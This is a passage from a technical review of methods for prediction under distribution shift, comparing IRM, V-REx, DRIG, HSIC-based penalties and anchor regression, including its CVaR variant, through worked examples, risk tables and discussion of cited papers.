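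They also predict house values for 20,640 Californian census block groups, training on some regions and testing on the others. Latitude and longitude serve as Z, and the predictors include income, house age and temperature. The boosted control function has lower test error than ordinary boosted trees in three splits, including the one that trains on the north and tests on the south, and about the same test error in the rest. The gain is modest, but the two methods have similar accuracy in the training regions, and the test regions lie outside the training range of Z.

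### How HSIC-X-pen performs under simulated shifts

HSIC-X-pen, which adds the predictive loss to the kernel penalty, should approach the most accurate invariant predictor as the weight λ on the predictive loss goes to zero. The consistency theorem for HSIC-X does not establish this, because it assumes that independence identifies the causal function. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore check the claim in a simulation where it doesn't. There are two confounders, H₁ and H₂, and

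X₁ = H₁·1(Z ≤ 3.5) + 0.1Z + 2Z·ε₁

X₂ = H₂ + ε₂

Y = f⁰(X₁, X₂) + H₁ + H₂

The confounders and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Z lies between 0 and 4, and the indicator 1(Z ≤ 3.5) means that X₁ is confounded only when Z is at most 3.5. A parameter i controls the distribution of Z, which exceeds i with probability i/4 and is uniform on either side of i. Training uses 3,000 observations with i = 0.5, so seven out of eight values of Z are below 0.5 and only about 2% are above 3.5. Across the test distributions, i increases in steps to 3.99, where Z is almost always close to 4.

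This design meets the main conditions of the second theorem. Z has the same support throughout, and near i = 4 the one predictor that Z affects is no longer related to H₁. X₂ remains confounded with Y through H₂, but Z never changes that relationship.

When f⁰(X₁, X₂) = X₁ + X₂, these equations give the risks that the four rival predictors would have with unlimited data. The corrections in the table are again relative to the causal coefficients.

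| Predictor | Correction to X₁ | Correction to X₂ | Training risk | Risk at i = 3.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.23 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 4.8 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 100 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 4.1 |
| Most accurate invariant | 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Causal | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

Least squares uses X₁ as a proxy for H₁, which works when Z is small. When Z is near 4, X₁ is mostly noise with a standard deviation of about 8, so it is useless as a proxy. Anchor regression barely corrects this, even with the large penalty that Saengkyongam and colleagues chose, because Z has a weak effect on the mean of X₁ and a strong effect on its variance.

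The fitted models in the experiment mostly match these figures. HSIC-X-pen and the causal function are far more stable than least squares and anchor regression, and HSIC-X-pen has lower error than anchor regression in most cases. The causal function is the most stable, but it is too conservative when the shift is small. It ignores the information X₂ carries about H₂, even though that information stays reliable under any shift in Z. Saengkyongam and colleagues conclude that HSIC-X-pen gives the best trade-off between stability and accuracy. They run the comparison with linear and nonlinear causal functions, using both the correct basis functions and a neural network.

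This comparison uses the true causal function, which an analyst could not have estimated from these data. But the simulation was designed to suit HSIC-X-pen, since the shift acts mainly on the variance of X₁ and not at all on X₂. A shift in X₂ would increase the risk of HSIC-X-pen and leave that of the causal function unchanged, as the shift in X₁ did in the first example.

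## Which independence should be penalised when the data come in labelled environments?

The guarantees for instruments assume that Z affects Y only through X. An environment label E, such as a hospital or a year, often also changes how noisy Y is, how common a disease is, or how doctors record symptoms. The residual of the causal function may then depend on E, so an analyst has to decide which part of the relationship between X, Y and E should stay fixed. Researchers have proposed penalties based on at least five different answers, and these can produce opposite predictors from the same data.

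### Five conditions and their penalties

Let r_e(f) be the risk of f in environment e and, as before, let R be the residual. Many of these methods use neural networks, which turn X into a list of features φ(X), called a representation, and compute the prediction from it.

| Condition | What must be the same in every environment | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| R ⊥ E | The distribution of the errors | HSIC(R, E) |
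| φ(X) ⊥ E | The distribution of the features | Adversarial, MMD or covariance matching |
| φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | The distribution of the features within each class of Y | The same, within each class |
| Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | The distribution of Y for given features | IRM's gradient penalty, for a weaker version |
| Equal risks | The average loss | Variance of the risks |

There are three common ways to match feature distributions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two environments with a kernel k. If φ and φ′ are the features of two independent draws from environment 1, and ψ and ψ′ those of two draws from environment 2, it is

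MMD² = E[k(φ, φ′)] + E[k(ψ, ψ′)] − 2E[k(φ, ψ)]

Covariance matching uses ‖C₁ − C₂‖², the sum of squared differences between the two feature covariance matrices, so it ignores any other difference. The adversarial method, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, trains a second network d to guess E from the features, and trains φ to make it fail:

min over φ, w · max over d of E[ℓ(Y, w(φ(X)))] − μ · E[ℓ_E(E, d(φ(X)))]

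Here w computes the prediction from the features, ℓ_E is the loss of the guess and μ is the penalty weight.

To make the features independent of E given Y, the analyst computes one of these distances within each class of Y and adds up the results. This doesn't work directly for a continuous Y, so *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* regresses both φ(X) and E on Y and computes HSIC between the two sets of residuals. The method assumes that the residuals are independent of Y, which cannot hold exactly for an environment label whose frequencies depend on Y.

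The penalty for unequal risks comes from Krueger and colleagues (2021), whose method V-REx minimises

Σ_e r_e(f) + β · Var(r_1(f), …, r_m(f))

over m training environments. They motivate it as protection against test environments in which the training differences in risk become larger.

### How IRM turns its condition into a gradient penalty

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed the best-known method for data in labelled environments in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM). They look for a representation φ on which a single function w is optimal in every environment. They call the resulting predictor invariant, by which they do not mean that its residual is independent. The full problem is to minimise the total risk Σ_e r_e(w∘φ) over φ and w, subject to no other function of φ(X) having lower risk than w in any environment.

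For squared loss, the best function of the features is the conditional mean of Y, so the constraint requires E[Y | φ(X)] to be the same function in every environment. This is weaker than Y ⊥ E given φ(X), which requires the whole conditional distribution of Y given φ(X) to be the same in every environment, including its spread and shape around the mean.

Each constraint contains its own minimisation, so solving the problem directly is impractical. Arjovsky and colleagues show that one substitute, fitting the best w in each environment and penalising the differences, fails even in a small linear example. As φ's weight on an unreliable feature shrinks, the best w's weight on it grows to compensate, so the penalty jumps at exactly the solution the analyst wants.

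They penalise a gradient instead. Rescaling φ and w in opposite directions leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fix w at the number 1 and let φ produce the prediction f itself. The practical objective, IRMv1, is

Σ_e r_e(f) + λ · Σ_e (d/dw r_e(w·f) at w = 1)²

The derivative is zero if multiplying the predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk in that environment. With squared loss it equals −2·E_e[f(X)·R], so IRMv1 penalises the average product of prediction and residual within each environment. Sampling noise would inflate the square of an estimate from one small random batch, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two independent batches to get an unbiased estimate.

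### Testing the conditions on one example

The IRM paper uses this model to compare methods:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

All noise is normal with mean zero, and σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor that still works when an intervention changes the equation for X₂, for instance by fixing X₂ at a million. Any nonzero weight on X₂ could then produce an arbitrarily large error, so the right predictor for their purpose is f = X₁.

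Least squares on the pooled data gives coefficients of 1/16 for X₁ and 15/16 for X₂, with an average training risk of 0.94. The table shows whether each single-variable predictor satisfies each condition, with φ(X) equal to the variable used.

| Condition | f = X₁ | f = X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| R ⊥ E | Fails: residual variance σ² | Holds: residual variance 1 |
| φ(X) ⊥ E | Fails: variance σ² | Fails: variance 2σ² + 1 |
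| φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | Fails: variance σ²/2 given Y | Holds: variance 1 given Y |
| Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | Fails: variance σ² given X₁ | Fails: mean and variance both change |
| IRM's version: same E[Y given φ(X)] | Holds: slope 1 | Fails: slope 2σ²/(2σ² + 1) |
| Equal risks | Fails: 10 and 20 | Holds: 1 and 1 |

X₁ satisfies only IRM's condition. Y is not fully independent of E given X₁, because Y varies more around X₁ in the second environment.

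With coefficients a for X₁ and b for X₂, the risk is

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

which is free of σ² only at a = 0 and b = 1. A strong penalty on residual dependence or on unequal risks therefore leads to f = X₂, the predictor that IRM is meant to avoid. Dividing each risk by the variance of Y would give X₁ equal relative risks of 1/2, but only because signal and noise grow together in this model. Anchor regression returns the least-squares solution for every γ ≥ 1, since all the means are zero.

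The better predictor depends on what changes next. If only σ² changes, rising to 100, X₂ still has a risk of 1 but X₁ has a risk of 100. A change in the equation for X₂ can reverse the ranking, but the training data contain no such change. IRM selects X₁ because it treats any variation in a regression slope as a sign that the relationship is unreliable. Here the slope of Y on X₂ only changes from 0.952 to 0.976, and dropping X₂ raises the average training risk from 0.94 to 15, so λ has to be very large for IRM to select X₁.

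If the second environment had increased the noise in X₂ and left σ² alone, X₁ would satisfy all five conditions and X₂ none.

Requiring the features themselves to have the same distribution in both environments works badly here. No linear combination of X₁ and X₂ has the same variance in both, so only nonlinear features, such as the sign of X₁, can meet this requirement.

### Hidden confounding reverses the result

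In the worked example from the first section, X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. Let the two environments be A = +1 and A = −1. The residual is independent of the environment only if the slope is the causal one, 1. The causal function does not satisfy IRM's condition, because its residual contains 2H and is therefore correlated with X.

IRMv1 gives the least-squares slope of 5/3 for every λ. In both environments the average of X² is 3 and the average of XY is 5, so this slope has zero penalty. The causal slope has a penalty of 16 in each environment. The full IRM condition fails for X, because the conditional mean of Y is 2X − 1 when A = +1 and 2X + 1 when A = −1. But the IRMv1 penalty measures only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the error, so it doesn't detect the failure.

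IRM's main theorem excludes this case by assuming that the noise in Y is independent of the causal variables. The noise level can change between environments, as in the previous example, but no hidden variable can influence both the causes and Y. The instrument setting allows the hidden confounder but not an environment that directly changes the noise in Y. An analyst choosing between the two penalties has to decide whether a hidden confounder or a direct effect of the environment on the noise is more likely.

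### When the frequency of Y changes

Suppose 50% of patients in one hospital have a disease, and 90% in another. In both hospitals, a test is correct for 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy patients. The test result is then independent of the hospital given disease status Y, and the test's error rate is 5% in both.

The test violates the other conditions. It is positive for 50% of patients in the first hospital and 86% in the second. A patient with a negative result has a 5% chance of disease in the first hospital and 32% in the second, so Y depends on the hospital given the test result. False negatives also make up 50% of the errors in the first hospital and 90% in the second.

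Forcing the features to be independent of the hospital would be disastrous here. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two disease frequencies. If the distribution of features given Y is the same in both hospitals, then

P₁(φ) − P₂(φ) = (π₁ − π₂) · [P(φ | sick) − P(φ | healthy)]

The left side can be zero only if the features have the same distribution in sick and healthy patients, which makes them useless for diagnosis.

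Zhao and colleagues (2019) prove a lower bound on the error that holds even if the distribution of the features given Y also varies. With two classes, for example, a classifier that uses only matched features must predict "sick" for the same fraction q of patients in both hospitals. Its error rate is at least |0.5 − q| in the first hospital and |0.9 − q| in the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4, however good the original measurements are. For the test above, they add up to 0.1.

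The published bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If d_Y is this distance between the two label distributions and d_φ the distance between the two feature distributions, the error rates add up to at least

(d_Y − d_φ)² / 2

whenever d_Y ≥ d_φ. With perfectly matched features this is only 0.07 in the example, much weaker than the direct argument, but it also covers features that match imperfectly. Matching remains popular when the test data have no labels, because the analyst can compute the distance between feature distributions without knowing Y. The bound shows that a low training error and closely matched features can still leave a large test error.

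Equalising the risks is more useful here. The risk in hospital e is π_e times the risk among sick patients plus (1 − π_e) times the risk among healthy ones. These totals agree across hospitals only if the two groups have the same risk, in which case the total risk stays the same for any disease frequency.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* assigns a different independence condition to each causal structure. If Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms, it requires φ(X) ⊥ E given Y. If X causes Y and a hidden variable affects the features, it requires Y ⊥ E given φ(X). It requires φ(X) ⊥ E only when a hidden variable affects both Y and some of the features that Y causes. Its method, SaCRL, measures violations of all three conditions with HSIC and shifts weight during training towards the condition that predictive features can best satisfy. In the X₁, X₂ example, this would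 favour X₂, which predicts Y almost perfectly and is independent of E given Y. However, the condition that is easiest to satisfy in training may not hold after the next distribution shift.

### Colored MNIST and the case against IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrate IRM on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but they flip it at random for 25% of the images, so the shape of the digit predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy. They then colour each image red or green so that colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

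A network trained in the usual way relies on colour and reaches about 17% test accuracy. IRM reaches about 67%, and a predictor that uses shape alone can reach at most 75%. These results don't help in choosing between the five conditions, because the joint distribution of shape and label is the same in all three environments, so a predictor based on shape satisfies every condition.

The theory behind IRM covers linear models, and Arjovsky and colleagues left the nonlinear case open. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (the number of independent linear features it keeps), the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments. For 20 inputs and rank 10, this is more than 12. In the same paper's linear simulations, which have 20 inputs and only three environments, IRM still estimates the coefficients more accurately than pooled least squares.

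In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues study classification where some features are reliable in every environment and others are unreliable because their relation to the label varies by environment. They show that linear IRM is guaranteed to find the best predictor based on the reliable features only if there are more training environments than unreliable features.

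A regression example shows why the number of environments matters. Let X₁ and the noise in Y = X₁ + ε both have variance 1, and let S₁ and S₂ be two noisy copies of Y. Their noise variances are 1 and 4 in one environment, and 4 and 1 in the other. Neither copy has a stable relationship with Y, but their average T does, because its noise variance is 5/4 in both environments. The predictor (5/9)X₁ + (4/9)T therefore satisfies IRM's condition in full, and its training risk is 0.56, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. If both copies reverse their sign in the test data, the predictor's risk rises to 3.12. The predictor would fail IRM's condition if training included a third environment with a different total noise variance.

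Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a nonlinear representation that nearly satisfies the IRMv1 penalty in training but behaves like ordinary risk minimisation on test data far from the training data, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath and colleagues identify a different weakness. Even with unlimited data, the practical penalty can accept predictors that the full condition rejects. One example is a version of Colored MNIST with two binary inputs, where all variables are ±1. Y agrees with X₁ 90% of the time in both environments, while X₂ agrees with Y 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The best predictor from X₁ alone is 0.8·X₁, with a risk of 0.36.

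A rival predictor outputs 0.956·X₁ when the two inputs agree and 0.294·X₁ when they disagree. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both environments, although it uses X₂.

| Predictor | Risk, X₂ agrees 80% | Risk, X₂ agrees 75% | Risk, X₂ agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rival with zero penalty | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Least squares, pooled | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The rival predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the predictor using X₁ alone for every λ, so strengthening the penalty does not help. When the relationship between X₂ and Y reverses, the rival does worse than a model fitted without the penalty. Colored MNIST, the original demonstration, was a favourable case for IRMv1 because, with its agreement rates and squared loss, no such rival exists among predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically.

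Several papers propose fixes to the method. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which predates these critiques, gives each environment its own classifier, averages the classifiers, and looks for an equilibrium in which no environment's loss can be reduced by changing its classifier alone. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a causal approach for nonlinear representations. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) add an information-bottleneck penalty, which limits how much information the features carry, and prove that it corrects some failures in linear classification. Later variants treat accuracy and invariance as two separate objectives, or average the penalty over many plausible classifiers to reduce overfitting. All of these methods can still learn only from the environments in the training data.

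### DRIG: using differences in variance as well as mean

Shen and colleagues take a different route with DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2026. They keep the linear model and bounded shifts of anchor regression, but allow environments to differ in variance as well as in mean. Let r₀(b) be the smallest of the environment risks for coefficient vector b. DRIG minimises

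r₀(b) + γ · Σ_e ω_e · (r_e(b) − r₀(b))

The weights ω_e are non-negative and add up to one. V-REx penalises any difference between the risks, whereas DRIG penalises only the excess over the risk in the easiest environment.

The model for environment e is

(X, Y) = B · (X, Y) + ε^e

where B holds the causal effects and is the same everywhere. The noise ε^e may change in any way between environments, and its components may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders. Interventions may act on X, Y or the confounders. In the test data, an unknown noise vector v replaces ε^e.

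Let S^e = E[ε^e(ε^e)ᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the noise. The main assumption is that some reference environment 0 has the smallest noise, so that S⁰ ⪯ S^e for every e. An analyst can check this without knowing B, because it holds exactly when the second-moment matrices of the observed variables have the same ordering. Shen and colleagues also prove versions of their results under a weaker assumption.

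They prove that the DRIG solution minimises the worst-case risk over all v with

E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S⁰ + γ · Σ_e ω_e · (S^e − S⁰)

The proof resembles the one for anchor regression. The residual is cᵀε^e for some vector c that depends on b and B, so the risk in environment e is cᵀS^e c. Substituting this into the objective gives cᵀ[S⁰ + γ Σ_e ω_e (S^e − S⁰)]c, which is also the maximum of cᵀE[vvᵀ]c under the constraint.

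At γ = 0, DRIG is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data with each environment weighted by ω_e. The objective is strictly convex for γ ≥ 1, so gradient descent finds the unique solution. The DRIG loss equals the anchor regression loss for every b if the environments differ only in their means, the anchor is zero in the reference environment, and the weights equal the environment frequencies.

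Anchor regression and DRIG differ when the variances change. In the earlier example where the environments differ only in the standard deviation of H, anchor regression could not improve on the least-squares slope of 17/7. With equal weights and γ = 5, DRIG gives a slope of 2.79. If the standard deviation of H then rises to 10, the risk is 8.6 for DRIG and 35.7 for least squares. As γ grows, the DRIG slope approaches 3, where the risk is 5.

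DRIG also protects in more directions than anchor regression. With two environments, anchor regression can add protection in at most two directions, however many variables the intervention changed, whereas DRIG can add it in every direction if the intervention increased the noise in all of them.

In the limit γ → ∞, the gradients of the risks must agree, which gives DRIG its name. For squared loss, this means that E_e[X·R], averaged over the environments, must equal its value in the reference environment. IRM requires the prediction and the residual to be uncorrelated in every environment, and the causal function violates this condition when a hidden confounder links X and Y. DRIG allows the correlation as long as it stays the same. In the limit, DRIG recovers the causal coefficients if all the predictors vary enough across environments and there are no interventions on Y or the hidden variables.

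In the X₁, X₂ example, the environments change the noise in Y, and the limit is f = X₂. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees protection only against larger versions of the changes seen in training.

Shen and colleagues test DRIG on single-cell data from an experiment that switched genes off one at a time with CRISPR. They predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data contain 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of these ten genes switched off. In the test environments, the switched-off genes are different ones, whose activity is never given to the model. From several hundred such environments, they keep the 50 where least squares fitted to the untreated cells predicts worst.

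DRIG's worst-case error over these 50 environments falls as γ increases and levels off beyond about γ = 5. Anchor regression also improves with γ but has a larger worst-case error, which suggests that the interventions change variances as well as means. Group DRO, which minimises the largest risk among the training environments, does worse than both. The choice of test environments makes least squares look worse than it would on a random sample, but it doesn't obviously favour DRIG over anchor regression.

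The second application predicts the heart rates of intensive-care patients from 31 variables. Shen and colleagues train on 784 patients from four US regions and test on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG has lower error than pooled least squares, but anchor regression and group DRO do not. The reference-environment assumption fails in these data, and the test set is small.

Two extensions use data from the test environment. DRIG-A chooses γ and the weights to match the second moments of the test data, and can do so with only unlabelled cases. DRIG-A+ replaces γ with a matrix, so that the protection can differ by direction, but it generally no longer recovers the causal coefficients. In the single-cell data, once a few labelled test cells are available, both beat the methods that use only training data. Their advantage over least squares fitted to those labelled cells shrinks as the number of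 cells grows.

### Independence between intervened variables

All the conditions so far involve the environment label. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, instead penalise dependence between two sets of features within one environment. Suppose A causes B, and an experimenter sets B at random in some of the data. A and B are independent in those data, so the features used to predict A should be independent of those used to predict B.

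Their medical example is a chest X-ray system that predicts pneumonia (A) and fluid around the lungs (B). Pneumonia can cause fluid, so the features for pneumonia may rely on visible fluid. Those features fail for patients who have fluid for another reason.

In a synthetic example of the problem, A and B are binary, and B equals A unless the experimenter sets it. Of the 40,000 training points, 400 come from an intervention on B. A standard network predicts A with 99.97% accuracy on observational data but only 58.56% on interventional data, where always guessing the more common value would give about 60%. Giving the interventional data as much total weight as the observational data raises interventional accuracy to 68.65% but lowers observational accuracy to 93.24%. A normalised version of HSIC between the two sets of features, computed on the interventional data, falls from 0.786 to 0.537.

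Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, penalises this remaining dependence during training. For linear models, they derive conditions on the share of interventional data under which the penalty lowers test error on interventional data. They also report gains over ordinary training on face images and toxic comments. The method requires labels for both variables and knowledge of which one the experimenter changed, so a hospital or year label would not be enough.

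### Invariances that only some environments share

A penalty that compares every pair of environments can remove a feature that is reliable in most hospitals but not all, even if that feature would help in the next hospital. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the condition φ(X) ⊥ E given Y.

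One objective rewards information about Y and subtracts a penalty for every pair of environments whose features differ given Y. Each new environment adds more non-negative penalties, so for a fixed penalty weight λ the best achievable value cannot rise. This argument assumes that adding an environment leaves the information about Y unchanged, but an environment with clearer measurements could increase it. In the reported experiments, test accuracy rises with the number of training environments and then falls. The training budget is fixed, so some of the decline may come from less training per environment.

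The MESSI method uses several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to each prediction. The penalty for an expert compares the features of two environments within a class, and it has more weight if the router sends many cases from both environments to that expert. Other terms keep the experts different from one another and spread the cases among them.

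The separation may be weaker than described. The weight for a pair of environments is the product of two sigmoid functions of the routing shares. With the usual logistic sigmoid, a pair that an expert never serves would still have a weight of 1/4, compared with a maximum of 1.

### How many environments and samples are enough?

For linear IRM, the number of environments has to grow with the number of inputs or unreliable features. Two papers from September 2026 address how many samples are needed, but neither settles the question.

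Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that the number of samples needed per environment falls as the number of environments rises, but never below a fixed minimum. In the proof, Zheng mistakenly takes the average training loss of a single classifier fitted to all environments to be no larger than that of separate classifiers fitted to each one, when it is no smaller. If two environments have opposite labels for the same inputs, any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many samples there are.

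In a companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), Zheng argues that a penalty on the size of the fitted function gives guarantees when samples are few. The first theorem, which the others depend on, fails when there are ten environments with one observation each and every loss is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under the theorem, the chance of an average loss of 0.6 or more would be about two in a billion, but the true chance is 38%. Neither paper includes experiments.

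Small environments also distort the penalties. On average, the squared mean residual in an environment with n records exceeds the squared systematic error by the residual variance divided by n. With a variance of 1 and 25 records, the excess is 0.04, as much as a real systematic error of 0.2 would add. A large γ multiplies both the excess and the real error's contribution, so an analyst with many small hospitals may be penalising mostly noise.

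## How much accuracy does protection cost, and how strong should the penalty be?

A penalised predictor is less accurate than least squares on data like the training data, and collecting more data does not remove the difference. Sampling error reduces accuracy further. This second loss shrinks with more data but can be much larger when the anchor has a weak effect. A sensible penalty strength therefore depends on both the sample and the shifts the analyst expects.

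### The price at each size of shift

In the original worked example, the causal slope is 1. If a predictor has slope 1 + d and an outside force moves X by t, its risk is

5 − 4d + (2 + t²)d²

The value of d is 2/3 for least squares, 2/7 for anchor regression with γ = 5, and 0 for the causal slope. Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot the resulting risks over a range of shifts, and the formula gives these values:

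| Predictor | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 1.8 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Causal slope | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The column for t = 1 also gives the training risk. On data like the training data, the penalty raises the risk by 12% and the causal slope raises it by 36%. If X stops shifting, the increases are 25% and 55%, respectively.

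Two predictors with distances d₁ and d₂ have the same risk when

t² = 4/(d₁ + d₂) − 2

| Comparison | Break-even t² | Break-even shift |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares and γ = 5 | 2.2 | 1.48 |
| Least squares and the causal slope | 4 | 2 |
| γ = 5 and the causal slope | 12 | 3.46 |

Of the three, least squares is best for shifts smaller than 1.48, anchor regression for shifts between 1.48 and 3.46, and the causal slope for anything larger.

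The risk depends on the shift only through t², so the same break-even points apply to the average of t² over many deployments. Suppose most new hospitals shift X by 1, as in training, and a few shift it by 4. Anchor regression has a lower average risk than least squares only if more than 8% of hospitals shift X by 4. An analyst responsible for the worst hospital might still choose anchor regression, since its risk there is about half that of least squares.

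### Sampling error when the anchor is weak

All these figures assume that the slopes are known exactly. In practice they are estimated, and stronger penalties usually make the estimates noisier. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) derives the large-sample variance for a similar model, in which every variable is normal and the confounder has half the effect on Y. With 1,000 observations, the standard error is 0.024 for least squares, 0.030 for γ = 5 and 0.045 for two-stage least squares. Sampling error is a minor concern in this model because the least-squares slope differs from the causal one by 0.33.

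A weak anchor changes this. If A moves X by only 0.1 instead of 1 in the worked example, the standard error of two-stage least squares with 1,000 observations rises from 0.07 to 0.71. An unbiased error in the slope adds, on average, (2 + t²) times its variance to the risk. With the weak anchor, this adds 1 when nothing shifts and 9 at t = 4, where the estimated causal slope then has a risk of about 14 instead of 5. The error therefore adds the most risk under large shifts, which are the reason for using the causal slope.

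Even these figures are optimistic. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, point out that two-stage least squares has no finite variance when there are only as many instruments as predictors. Occasional samples give extreme estimates, which the large-sample formula does not reflect. A finite γ keeps the estimate closer to least squares, which makes it more stable but biases it somewhat towards the confounded slope.

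### Small environments put a ceiling on the penalty

Sampling error also weakens the penalty itself. Suppose there are many environments of m records each, and a predictor has mean residual μ and residual variance σ² in one of them. The squared sample mean averages μ² + σ²/m, which includes the excess described earlier, and the sample variance, with divisor m, averages σ²(1 − 1/m). The environment's contribution to the anchor objective is therefore, on average,

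σ² · [1 + (γ − 1)/m] + γμ²

The penalty has increased the weight on the variance too. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the solution, so the analyst in fact gets

γ_eff = γm / (m + γ − 1)

| Records per environment | γ = 5 | γ = 25 | γ = 100 | γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The effective penalty cannot exceed the number of records per environment, however large γ is. Londschien notes this limit for both ordinary anchor regression and the new method described below. In the worked example, with ten patients from each of many hospitals, even an unlimited γ gives a slope of about 7/6 instead of 1. Bringing the slope closer to 1 would require more patients in each hospital, not more hospitals.

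If the environments are of equal size, the analyst can compensate by raising γ. For an effective value of 5, the formula gives γ = 9 with ten records per environment and γ = 6 with 25. Unequal sizes have no such simple correction. Londschien suggests subtracting an estimate of the excess, the sample variance divided by m − 1, from each squared mean residual. This removes the bias but makes the objective non-convex, so an optimiser may stop at a poor solution.

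### Why one γ can waste protection on rare shifts

Anchor regression protects against an ellipsoid of shifts whose shape depends on the average squared shift in each direction. A large shift that affects few environments adds little to this average, so the analyst has to raise γ to cover it. Raising γ expands the ellipsoid in every direction, including those where large shifts have never occurred.

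Londschien gives an example with two predictors, a two-part hidden confounder and no effect of X on Y:

X = δ + H + ε_X

Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε_Y

In 90% of the data (the common group), the shift δ is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). In the other 10% (the rare group), it is (0, 3) or (0, −3). Each component of H and ε_X has variance 1, while ε_Y has variance 2 in the common group and 1 in the rare group.

The average squared shift is 0.9 · 1² = 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 · 3² = 0.9 in the second, so the ellipsoid is a circle with squared radius 0.9γ. Covering the rare shift requires 0.9γ ≥ 9, or γ ≥ 10. A γ this large also protects against shifts of size 3 in the first predictor, three times the largest shift in that predictor in the training data, and the extra protection lowers accuracy in the common group.

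### CVaR anchor regression

CVaR anchor regression replaces the average in the penalty with an average over the worst environments. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. The method minimises

Σ_e w_e · Var_e(R) + γ · CVaR_α((mean_e R)²)

where w_e is the share of the data in environment e. The tail average CVaR_α is the mean of the largest squared mean residuals, taken over a fraction α of the data. Suppose three hospitals hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the records and have squared mean residuals of 1, 2 and 6. The ordinary average is 2.3. With α = 0.4, the tail consists of the whole third hospital and two thirds of the second, so its average is 4. With α = 0.2 or less, it is 6. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary anchor regression.

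The tail average includes only the mean residuals, whereas Group DRO and similar methods focus on the environments with the largest total risk, which may simply be the noisiest.

Londschien proves that this objective, too, equals a worst-case risk for every coefficient vector. The tail average is the largest average the analyst could get by reweighting the environments without increasing any weight by more than a factor of 1/α. Each permitted reweighting has its own average squared shift and so, by the argument used for anchor regression, its own ellipsoid. The method protects against every shift in the union of these ellipsoids. If α is no larger than the smallest environment's share, the union is the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ, so it contains every training shift when γ ≥ 1.

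In the two-group example, α = 0.1 and γ = 1 already cover the rare shift. The protected set is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±3), which lies inside the circle for γ = 10 but is much smaller. These are the coefficients and risks with unlimited data:

| Method | Coefficients | Risk, common group | Risk, rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 0.15, 0.15 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
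| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

For every γ, ordinary anchor regression gives the two predictors equal coefficients, because their average squared shifts are equal. No γ brings the risk in the rare group below 2.69. The tail average allows a large coefficient on the first predictor, which never shifts far, and a small one on the second. CVaR anchor regression therefore has a lower risk in both groups than ordinary anchor regression with γ = 5 or 10.

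Group DRO is close to least squares here, with a risk of 3.21 in each group. It does better than CVaR anchor regression on its own criterion, the largest risk in any training group. But because its coefficient on the second predictor is 0.35, its risk rises if the rare shift grows. If that shift doubles to 6, the risk in the rare group is 6.6 for group DRO and 3.0 for CVaR anchor regression.

The guarantee also assumes that the test data have the average noise of the training data. Under that assumption, the worst-case risk in the example is 3.35. The common group has a higher risk, 3.45, because its noise is above average. The guarantee can therefore cover a shift seen in training without bounding the risk in the environment where that shift occurred.

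### When the tail average does not help

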